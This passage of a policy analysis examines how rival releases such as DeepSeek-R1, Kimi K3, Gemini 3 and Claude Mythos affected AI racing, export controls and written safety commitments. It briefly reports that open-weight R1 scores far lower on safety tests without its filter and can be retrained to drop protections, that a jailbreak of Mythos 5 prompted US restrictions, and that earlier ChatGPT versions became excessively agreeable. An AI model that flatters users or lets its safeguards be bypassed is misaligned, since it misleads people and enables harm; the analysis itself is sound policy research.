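| 25–26 January | The app reaches first place among free apps in Apple's US store |
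| 27 January | Nvidia loses about 17%, or $593 billion, and the Nasdaq index 3.1% |

Specialists noticed V3 at once. Willison's *DeepSeek_V3.pdf* (2024) covered the report on the day it came out. Mowshowitz called V3 "The Six Million Dollar Model" in the subtitle of *DeepSeek v3* and complained that CNBC had made too much of its low cost. Amodei wrote that V3 was the real innovation and that Anthropic had taken notice in December. But Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* pointed out that V3 came out while most of the Western AI world was on Christmas holiday.

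V3 was already cheap, open and Chinese in December, so none of these qualities alone can explain why markets fell when they did. R1's reasoning ability was new in January, but US markets traded for four days after its release without a crash. The app's popularity fits the timing best. It was getting about 300,000 downloads a day, as many as Anthropic's Claude app had in the previous month.

Yet a surge of users should have been good for Nvidia, since more users need more chips. Investors must have sold because of what they concluded about cost. The Standard's *Sam Altman Praises DeepSeek R1 and Promises More From OpenAI* combined the two explanations: the chatbot's popularity seemed to undermine the assumption that better AI needs ever more computing power. Most likely, adoption brought DeepSeek to the attention of people who had never heard of V3, and its low cost then frightened them. R1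 also made the old cost figure more alarming, because a cheap model that matched o1 was a greater threat than one that matched GPT-4o.

The app itself benefited from an overhang. Mowshowitz's *DeepSeek Lemon, It's Wednesday* quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, suggesting that many people had used only small free models and were now using a reasoning model for the first time. R1 was free and showed its reasoning as it worked, whereas o1 displayed only the result. Like ChatGPT, R1 made an existing level of capability easy to try.

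The effect of nationality is harder to isolate. Thompson listed three reasons for the panic: China had caught up with the leading US laboratories, the costs were low, and DeepSeek had managed this despite the ban on advanced chips. He thought the first was probably the biggest thing he had missed, and compared it to September 2023, when the Chinese company Huawei announced a phone with an advanced Chinese-made chip. Specialists already knew that such chips existed, but the announcement shocked Washington, which greatly expanded its export controls. If an American company had released R1, Nvidia's shares might have fallen just as far, but Washington would hardly have been as alarmed.

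The open weights probably mattered least that day, because most people who downloaded the app had no use for them. But a company that was paying OpenAI could now run a reasoning model on its own servers for much less. Open weights also let new competitors start from a finished model, which is one way that news of lower costs brings more developers into the race.

### Was the low cost a break with the trend?

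Amodei argued that V3 was "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve". He guessed that the cost of training a model of fixed quality was falling about 4-fold a year. V3 came out roughly a year after the leading American models of its type and was, by his estimate, worse by an amount worth a factor of 2 in training cost. On trend, it should therefore have cost about an eighth as much as they did. Working backward, V3 beat the trend only if the American models had cost more than

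4 × 2 × $5.6 million ≈ $45 million.

Amodei said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's", which he took to mean that V3 was on trend at best.

The result depends heavily on the 4-fold rate. In 2020, Amodei's team had estimated that better algorithms were cutting costs by a factor of 1.68 a year. That rate is certainly too low for 2024, since it left out better hardware and progress had sped up, but using it would put the dividing line at about $19 million and make V3 cheaper than expected. Amodei also had reasons to play down DeepSeek's achievement, because it was a competitor and its success seemed to discredit the export controls he was defending.

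Others with less at stake agreed with much of Amodei's argument. The policy analyst Dean Ball, a skeptic of export controls, had bet that a Chinese company would reproduce o1's approach within three months of its release. Mowshowitz thought somebody would inevitably do so, but did not think people should have expected R1 to be this good this soon. The formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* imply that V3 followed the known relationship between a model's size and its cost, which supports one of Amodei's points.

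The case for a real break is stronger for R1-Zero. A reader of *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a copy of Amodei's essay on the forum LessWrong, asked whether R1-Zero had already been obvious to the big laboratories or Amodei was deliberately underemphasizing it. The reader noted that the team behind ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, considered R1-Zero much more important than R1. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1, so OpenAI's researchers can't have been very surprised that the method worked, though they may have been surprised that DeepSeek had it too.

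Engineers who followed costs closely saw R1 as a good result near the trend. Investors had assumed that only enormous spending could produce a model like o1, and US policymakers had assumed that export controls would hold China back.

The effect on racing depends more on what companies do with the savings. Amodei argued that they put the savings into building smarter models, and even spend more on training as it becomes more efficient, because a better model is worth so much. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, similarly predicted that demand for AI would skyrocket as it became cheaper. If both are right, DeepSeek's published methods speed up every laboratory. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a speedup of this kind makes pacing unstable unless safety research speeds up as well.

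### What rivals and governments did

Altman called R1 impressive, "particularly around what they're able to deliver for the price", in a post quoted in The Hill's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model 'impressive'*. He added that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Releasing products sooner because of a rival is racing by definition, and chief executives seldom say so plainly that they will do it.

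It is less clear how much time OpenAI gained. At the time of the crash, Mowshowitz already expected o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, within a week or two. OpenAI released it on 31 January, so DeepSeek could have moved the date by a few days at most. OpenAI let free users try o3-mini and charged developers 63% less than it had for o1-mini. It soon showed users more of the model's reasoning. These changes countered R1's main attractions, though prices were already falling.

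OpenAI also moved toward openness, but much more slowly. Days after the crash, Altman said the company needed a different open-source strategy. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss, its first language models with open weights since GPT-2 in 2019. Public weights can't be recalled, so OpenAI gave up a form of control it had kept for years. But the release took six months, which is long for a panicked response, and the company used part of that time to test what a malicious user could do by retraining the model.

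No known evidence links R1 specifically to a canceled test or a broken safety commitment. The public record of Google's response to ChatGPT includes slides about a faster review and accounts of an overruled risk assessment, while the record of responses to R1 consists of a promise on social media and a price cut. Reporters may not have obtained the relevant documents. Or news of lower costs may put less pressure on safety reviews, because a company can respond by cutting prices or making its models more efficient without skipping a test.

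President Trump called R1 a "positive development" and "a wakeup call for our industries", according to Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* (2025). Even before the crash, Mowshowitz had worried that the government might react jingoistically and do something reckless because it believed it was behind. He compared the mood to the "missile gap", the Cold War scare over exaggerated Soviet missile numbers.

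DeepSeek's chips seemed to include some that Nvidia had shipped before a ban, some that it could still sell and some that smugglers had probably brought in. Amodei wanted stricter export controls, including a ban on sales of the H20, a weaker chip that was still legal to export. The US government began to require licenses for H20 exports in April 2025, then allowed sales again that summer. Officials had been tightening the rules for years before R1, so R1 was at most one of several causes of the license requirement.

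Such controls could in principle make restraint easier. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a leader with a wide and visible lead can be careful without falling behind. In his essay, however, Amodei argues for the controls in terms of military power and the chance to turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. A government that accepts this argument has as much reason to use its lead to go faster as to work on safety.

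### Safety after the weights are public

Publishing the weights affected safety more directly than anything DeepSeek's rivals did. In the later version of its R1 paper, the company reported that R1 averaged 95.0% on six safety benchmarks with an outside filter and 85.9% without it. OpenAI's o1 scored 93.6%. The filter checks a user's request for risky words and, if it finds any, sends the conversation to V3 for review. Anyone who runs the weights privately can leave the filter out.

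The difference was greatest on HarmBench, a set of requests that a safe model should refuse. R1 scored 89.3% with the filter and 35.0% without. DeepSeek attributed R1's low score to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics, so the score exaggerates the danger. But the company acknowledged that people could trick R1 into producing plans for explosives, that its reasoning made such plans more workable, and that further training could remove its protections. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei discussed how readily DeepSeek's model generated information about bioweapons.

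Some of the safety results date from April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released the weights to the public. DeepSeek may have run other tests before the release.

Open weights also weaken a rival's reasons for restraint. A company that withholds a dangerous model gives up revenue in the hope of keeping the capability from people who would misuse it. If those people can download a similar model, the company still loses the revenue but protects hardly anyone. This argument applies only to capabilities that the open model has. In January 2025, R1 was at about the level of o1, so the argument did not justify OpenAI rushing o3.

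### Kimi K3: a more capable open model

Another Chinese release caused a similar scare on 17 July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Investors immediately talked of a second DeepSeek moment, but capability was a larger part of the news than it had been with R1.

象先志 (2026), in *月之暗面带来“第三次冲击”*, wrote that the DeepSeek shock had made people doubt that good AI required so much computing power, whereas the K3 shock made them doubt that American companies could keep charging extra for the best models. At its release, K3 ranked first for building web pages on the voting site Arena, with 1,679 points against 1,631 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. By the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer K3's answer to Fable 5's about 57% of the time. K3 cost about $0.94 per task on Artificial Analysis' tests, roughly half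 as much as Claude Opus 4.8 at $1.80, though it was not especially cheap for a Chinese model.

| | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | Kimi K3, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Level of capability | About equal to o1, with o3 already announced | Ahead of Fable 5 at building web pages |
| Cost | $5.6 million for the base model's final run | About half of Opus 4.8's cost per task |
| Market reaction | Nvidia down 17% in a day | US chip index down about 5% in early trading |
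| Who stood to lose | Mainly chipmakers | AI developers as well as chipmakers |

Tony Sycamore, an analyst at the trading company IG, said that estimates of the combined value of OpenAI and Anthropic had fallen by $314 billion, according to *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026). Neither company was publicly traded, so this figure is less certain than Nvidia's loss. K3 was also only one cause of the market's fall. Chip shares had already dropped more than 4% the day before, and conflict between the United States and Iran was pushing up the price of oil. Shares in two Chinese competitors, Zhipu and MiniMax, fell 28% and 16%, more than those of any large American company, though both had other problems that week.

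Some analysts thought investors were repeating their mistake of January 2025. TechNews' *中國 AI 模型嚇壞華爾街* (2026) reported the view that investors had misunderstood the news and that K3 would benefit chipmakers and data centers. Liu (2026), in *Another ‘DeepSeek moment’?*, also found analysts who expected demand for computing to keep rising. Nadella had made the same argument about R1, and it had held up well, since American companies spent far more on data centers after 2025.

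The complaint about overreaction concerns chip stocks, however, and has little bearing on racing. A developer could be sure that demand for chips would grow and still fear K3, because a rival with a comparable model can take its customers. Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, cited analysts who thought K3 could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks". A developer that fears losing its lead has a more direct reason to shorten a safety review than one that fears it paid too much for chips.

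### How far open models lag

In 2026, open models were a few months behind closed ones. *How far behind is open-source AI?* measures the gap as the time between a closed model reaching a score on Artificial Analysis' index and an open model matching it. Around the middle of the year, apparently before K3 came out, the best open model was GLM-5.2, which was 3.4 months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The smallest gap on record was 2.2 months, when DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

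Other estimates differ because they use different methods. Epoch AI found that open models lagged by an average of four months in the first part of 2026, or 8 points on its capability index. At the index's long-run pace of 14 points a year, 8 points would be about seven months of progress. A lag measured in months can therefore look short just because the leading models are improving quickly. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and gives a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions, but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

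Two of these analyses differ about DeepSeek, but they could both be right. According to *How far behind are open models?*, the gap between open and closed models was smallest around the release of R1. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the gap was widest, at 9.8 months, when V3 was released only a month earlier. V3 matched Claude 3 Opus, which had come out the previous March, while R1 came close to o1, which had been out for a few weeks. If so, DeepSeek closed most of a ten-month gap in one month by adding reasoning, which may help explain why R1 shocked people when V3 had not.

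A company that withholds a model can keep its capabilities from the public for roughly as long as open models lag behind. The lag may be longer for the most dangerous skills. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. That same month, its *Open-weight models* page listed a report that GLM 5.3, an open Chinese model, had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes.

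## GPT-4, Gemini 3 and Claude Mythos: surprises of capability

ChatGPT and DeepSeek-R1 caused alarm without doing much that existing models couldn't. OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023), Google's Gemini 3 (November 2025) and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) were clearly better than their predecessors, at least at some things. News of a capability gain might weaken restraint less than news about users or costs, because a powerful model can frighten people as well as tempt them. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, fear favors pacing and temptation favors racing. The three releases frightened people to very different degrees, so comparing them is a rough test of this idea.

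### GPT-4 and the call for a pause

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT. GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on a simulated American bar exam, while GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, had scored in the bottom 10%. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) also compares both models with the best published results from other developers' language models.

| Test | GPT-3.5 | Best rival language model | GPT-4 |
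|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 70.0% | 70.7% | 86.4% |
| Programming problems (HumanEval) | 48.1% | 26.2% | 67.0% |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM-8K) | 57.1% | 58.8% | 92.0% |

All three rival results came from Google. On two of the tests, Google's best model was level with GPT-3.5, which fits the view that the model behind ChatGPT was no more capable than its competitors' models. GPT-4 was well ahead on all three. Its mathematics score overstates its ability, because OpenAI had included some of that benchmark's training questions in GPT-4's training data. Some abilities hardly changed between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the two models got the same score on the essay section of a graduate admissions test.

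OpenAI itself had little reason to be surprised by GPT-4. Before training finished, it had predicted the model's success on most of the programming problems fairly accurately, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. Competitors had no such forecast, and OpenAI kept the model's size, training method and computing power secret, citing both competition and safety.

On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the laboratories refused, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio were among the first to sign, and more than 30,000 people eventually did. ChatGPT had prompted nothing comparable in its first three months.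 But the signatories were also objecting to the race that ChatGPT had set off, so GPT-4's abilities were only part of the reason for the letter.

No major laboratory announced a pause. In April, Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time, but he said this to correct a claim in an early version of the letter. Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the letter appeared, and xAI introduced its first chatbot that November.

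Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company Baidu had all prepared their March 2023 chatbot launches before GPT-4 came out. Anthropic released Claude on the same day as GPT-4, Baidu presented Ernie two days later, and Google opened Bard to the public within a week. Google took much longer to build a model that could compete with GPT-4. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) reports that by December 2023 Google's first Gemini model was matching ChatGPT on a series of benchmarks. GPT-4 must have raised the standard that Google was aiming for, but Google was already hurrying because of ChatGPT.

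### What OpenAI's forecasters predicted

OpenAI tried to find out in advance whether GPT-4 would cause racing. Under the heading "Acceleration" in the system card, which described the model's risks, the company wrote that it feared competition would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring powerful AI sooner. Partly for this reason, it spent six months on safety research and testing before the launch.

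OpenAI recruited forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions to predict how changes to GPT-4's timing, publicity and commercial release would affect concrete signs of acceleration. They expected less acceleration if OpenAI delayed the launch by a further six months or launched GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3.

OpenAI was less confident about quiet launches, writing that recent releases had shown how little a quiet launch can achieve, particularly when a new capability is easy to use. It didn't name the releases, but ChatGPT fits the description, since OpenAI had introduced it as a modest research preview. Delay seems the more dependable precaution, because a company can't stop users from telling their friends about a model it launched quietly.

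The exercise is suggestive at best. The system card gives no probabilities, mentions no change to the launch plan because of the forecasts, and calls the approach experimental. Nobody can check the predictions, because GPT-4 came out only once. OpenAI also concluded that GPT-4's main effect abroad would be to increase demand for competitors' products there. The company therefore expected part of the pressure to come from customers, even though GPT-4 was news mainly because of its abilities.

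### Gemini 3 and OpenAI's code red

Google released Gemini 3 in mid-November 2025 and added it to its search engine and other products the same day. It outperformed OpenAI's best model on several benchmarks. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button as Sam Altman Declares ‘Code Red’*, Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, wrote that after two hours with Gemini 3 he wouldn't go back to ChatGPT. On 1 December, Altman sent OpenAI's employees a memo declaring a "code red", the phrase Google's management had used about ChatGPT three years earlier.

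Altman explained that it was "a critical time for ChatGPT" (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). OpenAI postponed advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse, according to PPC Land. It wanted employees to make ChatGPT faster, more reliable, more personal and able to answer a wider range of questions, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Declares ‘Code Red’ Alert in Face of Increasing Google Gemini Threat*. These were mostly product improvements, but Altman also promised a new reasoning model within days and said it beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's own tests.

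OpenAI could have been worried about its users or about its models, but the user figures alone don't explain the timing of Altman's memo. Gemini's app had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October, helped by Nano Banana, an image generator that Google released in August. That growth came before Gemini 3, and the memo came after it. November's web traffic was hardly an emergency either. Visits to Gemini's website rose 14.3% from October to 1.35 billion, while ChatGPT's fell 2 or 3% to 5.84 billion, more than four times Gemini's.

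Kahn and colleagues suspect that Gemini 3's performance was what really frightened Altman. Google credited part of the improvement to pre-training, which many in the industry had thought could yield little more. Several of OpenAI's own large pre-training runs that year were rumored to have failed to produce better models. If so, Gemini 3 was evidence that Google knew how to do something OpenAI didn't.

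But a better rival model was frightening mainly because customers might switch to it. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and colleagues that if Google overtook OpenAI in raw performance, OpenAI would basically lose its business of selling model access to developers. PC Gamer's *Sam Altman says Google is 'still a huge threat'* summarizes an interview in which Altman made a similar point about consumers. He thought that people want to use a single AI platform, and that one "magical experience" can make someone a lasting user. A company that believes this will react to a better rival before many users have left, because it doesn't expect to win them back. Windows Central reported that Altman later indicated Gemini 3 had hurt ChatGPT's figures less than OpenAI had feared.

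The code red probably did not shorten any safety work. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, ten days after the memo, but selected customers had been testing it for several weeks, according to Fortune (2025), so the model must have existed before the memo. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, said the extra resources had helped but had not determined the release date. IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Rushes GPT-5.2 to Market After 'Code Red'* reported that some employees wanted to postpone the release, apparently to improve the model further rather than to address safety concerns.

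The most relevant worry was about relying more on user feedback. Inside Telecom's *OpenAI Races Ahead in a Code Red Push for GPT-5.2* reported that employees were uneasy because earlier versions of ChatGPT had become excessively agreeable when OpenAI trained them too heavily on such feedback. The report is secondhand, but the risk is plausible, and it would come from competing for users rather than from matching Gemini 3's abilities.

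A code red is also less dramatic than it sounds. Altman expected to declare one once or twice a year for a long time, and OpenAI had already done so over DeepSeek and over Anthropic's Claude. Mark Chen, its research chief, told Bloomberg that the practice was a way to focus on a single goal. Because OpenAI declared code reds over both cheap rivals and capable ones, the declarations don't show which kind it feared more.

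### Claude Mythos Preview

Unlike Gemini 3, which alarmed managers at OpenAI, Claude Mythos Preview alarmed its own developer, Anthropic. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model had found nearly all of them without human guidance. One flaw had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in a line of widely used video software that automated tools had tested five million times without detecting it.

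Anthropic had a commercial interest in making its model sound powerful, but the British government's tests support much of its account. In the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model had completed before April 2025. It was also the first to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute couldn't say whether it would succeed against a well-protected target.

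This surprised even people who had expected fast progress. In February the AI Security Institute had estimated that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded that trend.

Anthropic decided not to offer Mythos Preview to the general public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. The partners were to find and repair flaws before attackers had comparable tools, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. Willison (2026) supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

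By withholding the model, Anthropic gave up sales to everyone except its partners. The loss was reduced by its plan to charge the partners once their free credits ran out, and by the publicity, since calling a model too dangerous to sell widely is very effective advertising. Still, a company interested only in revenue would presumably have sold it to more people.

Anthropic restricted release but not development. It said it eventually wanted to offer models of this class widely, but would first test new safeguards on a less dangerous model. In the same announcement, it described the cyber capabilities that had led it to hold the model back as another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a "decisive lead" in AI.

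### How soon others caught up

Anthropic had warned that similar capabilities would soon spread, and they did.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and restricts access |
| By 13 May | GPT-5.5, which is generally available, matches it in British tests |
| 12 June | The US government restricts Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |
| 30 June | The government lifts the restrictions |
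| 30 June | Press reports compare the open model GLM-5.2 with Mythos at finding flaws |
| 17 July | Moonshot introduces Kimi K3, another open model |

On a set of expert-level tasks from the AI Security Institute, GPT-5.5 had a pass rate of 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4, had a pass rate of 52.4%. The security specialist Bruce Schneier pointed out on 13 May that anyone could use GPT-5.5, and *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) adds that a smaller, cheaper model did just as well with more help from the user. Anthropic's decision had therefore kept this level of ability off the open market for about five weeks at most, apart from anything OpenAI's safeguards blocked.

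OpenAI can't have built GPT-5.5 in response to Mythos, because developing a model takes months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute increasingly sees hacking skills as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. That makes it difficult for a developer to be cautious about hacking while racing to improve everything else. But OpenAI could still choose how to release the model. Anthropic had considered a comparable model too dangerous for general availability, and its warning didn't stop OpenAI, its closest competitor, from making GPT-5.5 generally available. OpenAI may have trusted its safeguards more.

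In early June, *'It's a hurricane warning'* (Nickel and Miller, 2026) cited estimates that China would have a model comparable to Mythos within six to 12 months. On 30 June, Tech.co's *China Rivals Mythos With New Cybersecurity AI Model* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, already rivaled Mythos at spotting vulnerabilities, though it was weaker in general. Spotting vulnerabilities is only one part of an attack. According to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Z.ai cofounder Jie Tang had predicted in June that China would match Mythos before the end of the year, so he presumably thought it had not yet done so.

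Some Chinese observers saw Anthropic's caution as a threat. One commentator, translated in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, argued that Chinese companies would fall further behind if American ones stopped offering their best models to the public, because the Chinese companies could no longer train their own models on the outputs and would struggle to find out how the best models solved problems. A laboratory that believes this has more reason to race after a rival withholds a model than after a normal launch. Li (2026), an official at a Chinese foreign policy institute, warned in *AI’s Mythos Moment Arrives* that geopolitical competition might intensify.

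There were signs of caution in Beijing too. Reuters reported on 7 July that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models, and later that month President Xi Jinping said that AI must always remain under human control. Yet Moonshot released Kimi K3 with no sign of close official scrutiny. ChinaTalk's contributors disagreed about what would happen when a Chinese company built a true equivalent of Mythos. Three of them put the chance of an open release with little intervention at 20%, 35% and 45%.

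### The US restrictions

The US government reacted more slowly than Anthropic, then moved abruptly. On 2 June 2026, an executive order asked companies to voluntarily submit new models for safety testing 30 days before general release. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the period had reportedly been 90 days until companies lobbied against it. By the time of the order, Anthropic was preparing Mythos Preview's successors, Mythos 5 for vetted users and Fable 5 for everyone.

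On 12 June the Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to block every foreign national from both models, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched the models off for all customers to make sure it complied. The order reportedly followed a report from Amazon about a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards), and White House officials worried that China could use the jailbreak to reach Mythos 5, according to RANE (2026).

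Anthropic disagreed with the government about the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it wrote that the technique had uncovered only a few minor, already known flaws, which GPT-5.5 and other public models could find without a jailbreak. It argued that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. Anthropic was defending its own product, but the British results for GPT-5.5 make the comparison credible.

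The government soon relaxed its controls. On 26 June it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to what a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). Four days later it lifted the remaining controls, after Anthropic agreed to look proactively for security risks and cooperate with officials. OpenAI had meanwhile limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group, reportedly at the government's request.

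These measures delayed some releases but showed little restraint. The order concerned foreigners' access, while the United States kept the capability for itself. Anthropic's engineers were reportedly helping the National Security Agency use Mythos in operations against adversaries. The Pentagon was also in a legal dispute with Anthropic, which may have made officials less patient with the company. As Chatham House noted, limits on a finished model do not slow the development of the next one.

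### Does capability news carry a warning?

Mythos Preview is the best evidence for the idea. Its abilities led Anthropic to forgo sales, and neither ChatGPT's user numbers nor DeepSeek's low costs had led a developer to do anything similar. But Gemini 3 was also a capability surprise, and it produced an emergency at OpenAI with no known increase in caution. The kind of new ability seems to matter more than the size of the improvement. Better answers to business questions are attractive, while the flaws Mythos Preview found in every major operating system endanger banks, governments and Anthropic's own customers, and engineers can verify them one by one. The 2023 letter mostly warned about systems more powerful than GPT-4, which nobody could test yet.

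News about adoption or cost can also come with warnings. Google's employees objected to Bard's dangerous advice, and people worried about what R1 would tell a would-be attacker once its weights were public, but these warnings were still about what the models could do. Popularity and open weights increased the number of people who might be harmed or cause harm, so a surprise about users or costs can make an existing danger more urgent without revealing a new one.

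Mythos is also difficult to use as evidence about racing because Anthropic was reacting to its own model, whereas racing is a reaction to a rival's. A rival that reads about Mythos learns both that such models are dangerous and that it is behind. OpenAI had a comparable model within weeks and made it generally available. OpenAI's choice is better evidence of how competitors respond to capability news than Anthropic's, although we don't know how OpenAI weighed the risks.

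Anthropic was also ahead when it chose to wait, and a leader has less to lose by waiting. Emery-Xu and colleagues' model predicts that a competitor with a wide, visible lead will be more careful, whatever kind of news it has received. Anthropic did release Fable 5 soon after GPT-5.5 had caught up, which would make sense if its caution had depended on its lead. But it had said in April that it intended to offer such models once it had better safeguards, so the timing fits either explanation. There is stronger evidence from October that its caution did not depend only on its lead, because it still limited its least restricted cyber tools to vetted security professionals long after it had lost the lead that made doing so less risky.

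None of the warnings stopped development. Laboratories trained more powerful models after the 2023 letter, and Anthropic had Mythos 5 ready about two months after it announced Mythos Preview, and repeated its calls for a global pause that same month. Three releases by three companies are too few to separate the effect of the news from differences between the companies. The most informative case would be a developer in third or fourth place that needs revenue, discovers a dangerous ability in its own model, and has to decide whether to sell the model.

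## Written safety commitments and the 2026 calls to slow down

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules for deciding whether to sell a dangerous model, including how a rival's conduct could change what they require of themselves. If either company expected a particular kind of news to weaken its caution, we might find that expectation in these documents.

### OpenAI's competitor clause

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers models that could help cause severe harm, for example by making it easier to build a biological weapon. A model with "High" capability would make an existing danger significantly worse, and a "Critical" one would create a new kind of danger. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a model at either level, and also during development if the model is Critical.

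The competitor clause applies when another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that its own safeguards would then prevent less harm, because the world would be more dangerous whatever OpenAI did. It could lower its safeguards for that type of capability, but only after rigorously confirming the facts and judging that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to prove that they were. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the OpenAI post that announced the new version, said more bluntly that in such a case "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that line.

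The conditions make the clause hard to use in a panic. A rumor or a high benchmark score would not be enough, because OpenAI would have to establish both what the rival's model can do and how well the rival protects it. The clause should also prevent two companies from repeatedly undercutting each other. If both had it and one lowered its safeguards to just above the other's, the second company could not respond by going lower still.

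But the least careful developer could still set the minimum for safeguards. An open-weight model with High capability would be an obvious trigger, since anyone who runs it privately can leave out the filters, as they can with DeepSeek-R1. OpenAI's safeguards would then only have to be stronger than almost none, and OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met its own conditions.

When OpenAI's safety advisory group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk that other developers' models already pose. The framework does not require OpenAI to announce publicly each time this comparison affects the decision.

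### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of these frameworks, in September 2023. The company originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, which Anthropic (2026) counts as one of the policy's successes.

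On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Its main argument was that catastrophic risk depends on what every developer does. If a careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said restraint by one company "wouldn't actually help anyone" if its rivals kept advancing.

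Anthropic said no particular surprise prompted the change. The company wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. It also gave more practical reasons. Tests had proved too ambiguous to show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. The strictest protections might also be impossible for one company to achieve, because the research organization RAND had concluded that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

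Anthropic gave Business Insider a simpler explanation for the change, citing "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported. The Wall Street Journal also attributed the change to competitive pressure. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that this explanation leaves a lot out but doesn't seem wrong. He added that many outsiders who follow the subject closely believe Anthropic broke its commitments.

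Anthropic considered keeping the promise in name by defining the future protections so loosely that it could easily meet them. To its credit, it decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy. But the promise had so far required only protections that Anthropic could manage. The company withdrew it before it became hard to keep, which is when a promise to pause matters most.

### Anthropic's new promises

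Anthropic replaced its old promise with a few promises about competitors. They appear in an appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. Only two of them could delay a model, and those two apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise | News that would release it |
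|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | A rival will soon have a comparable model |
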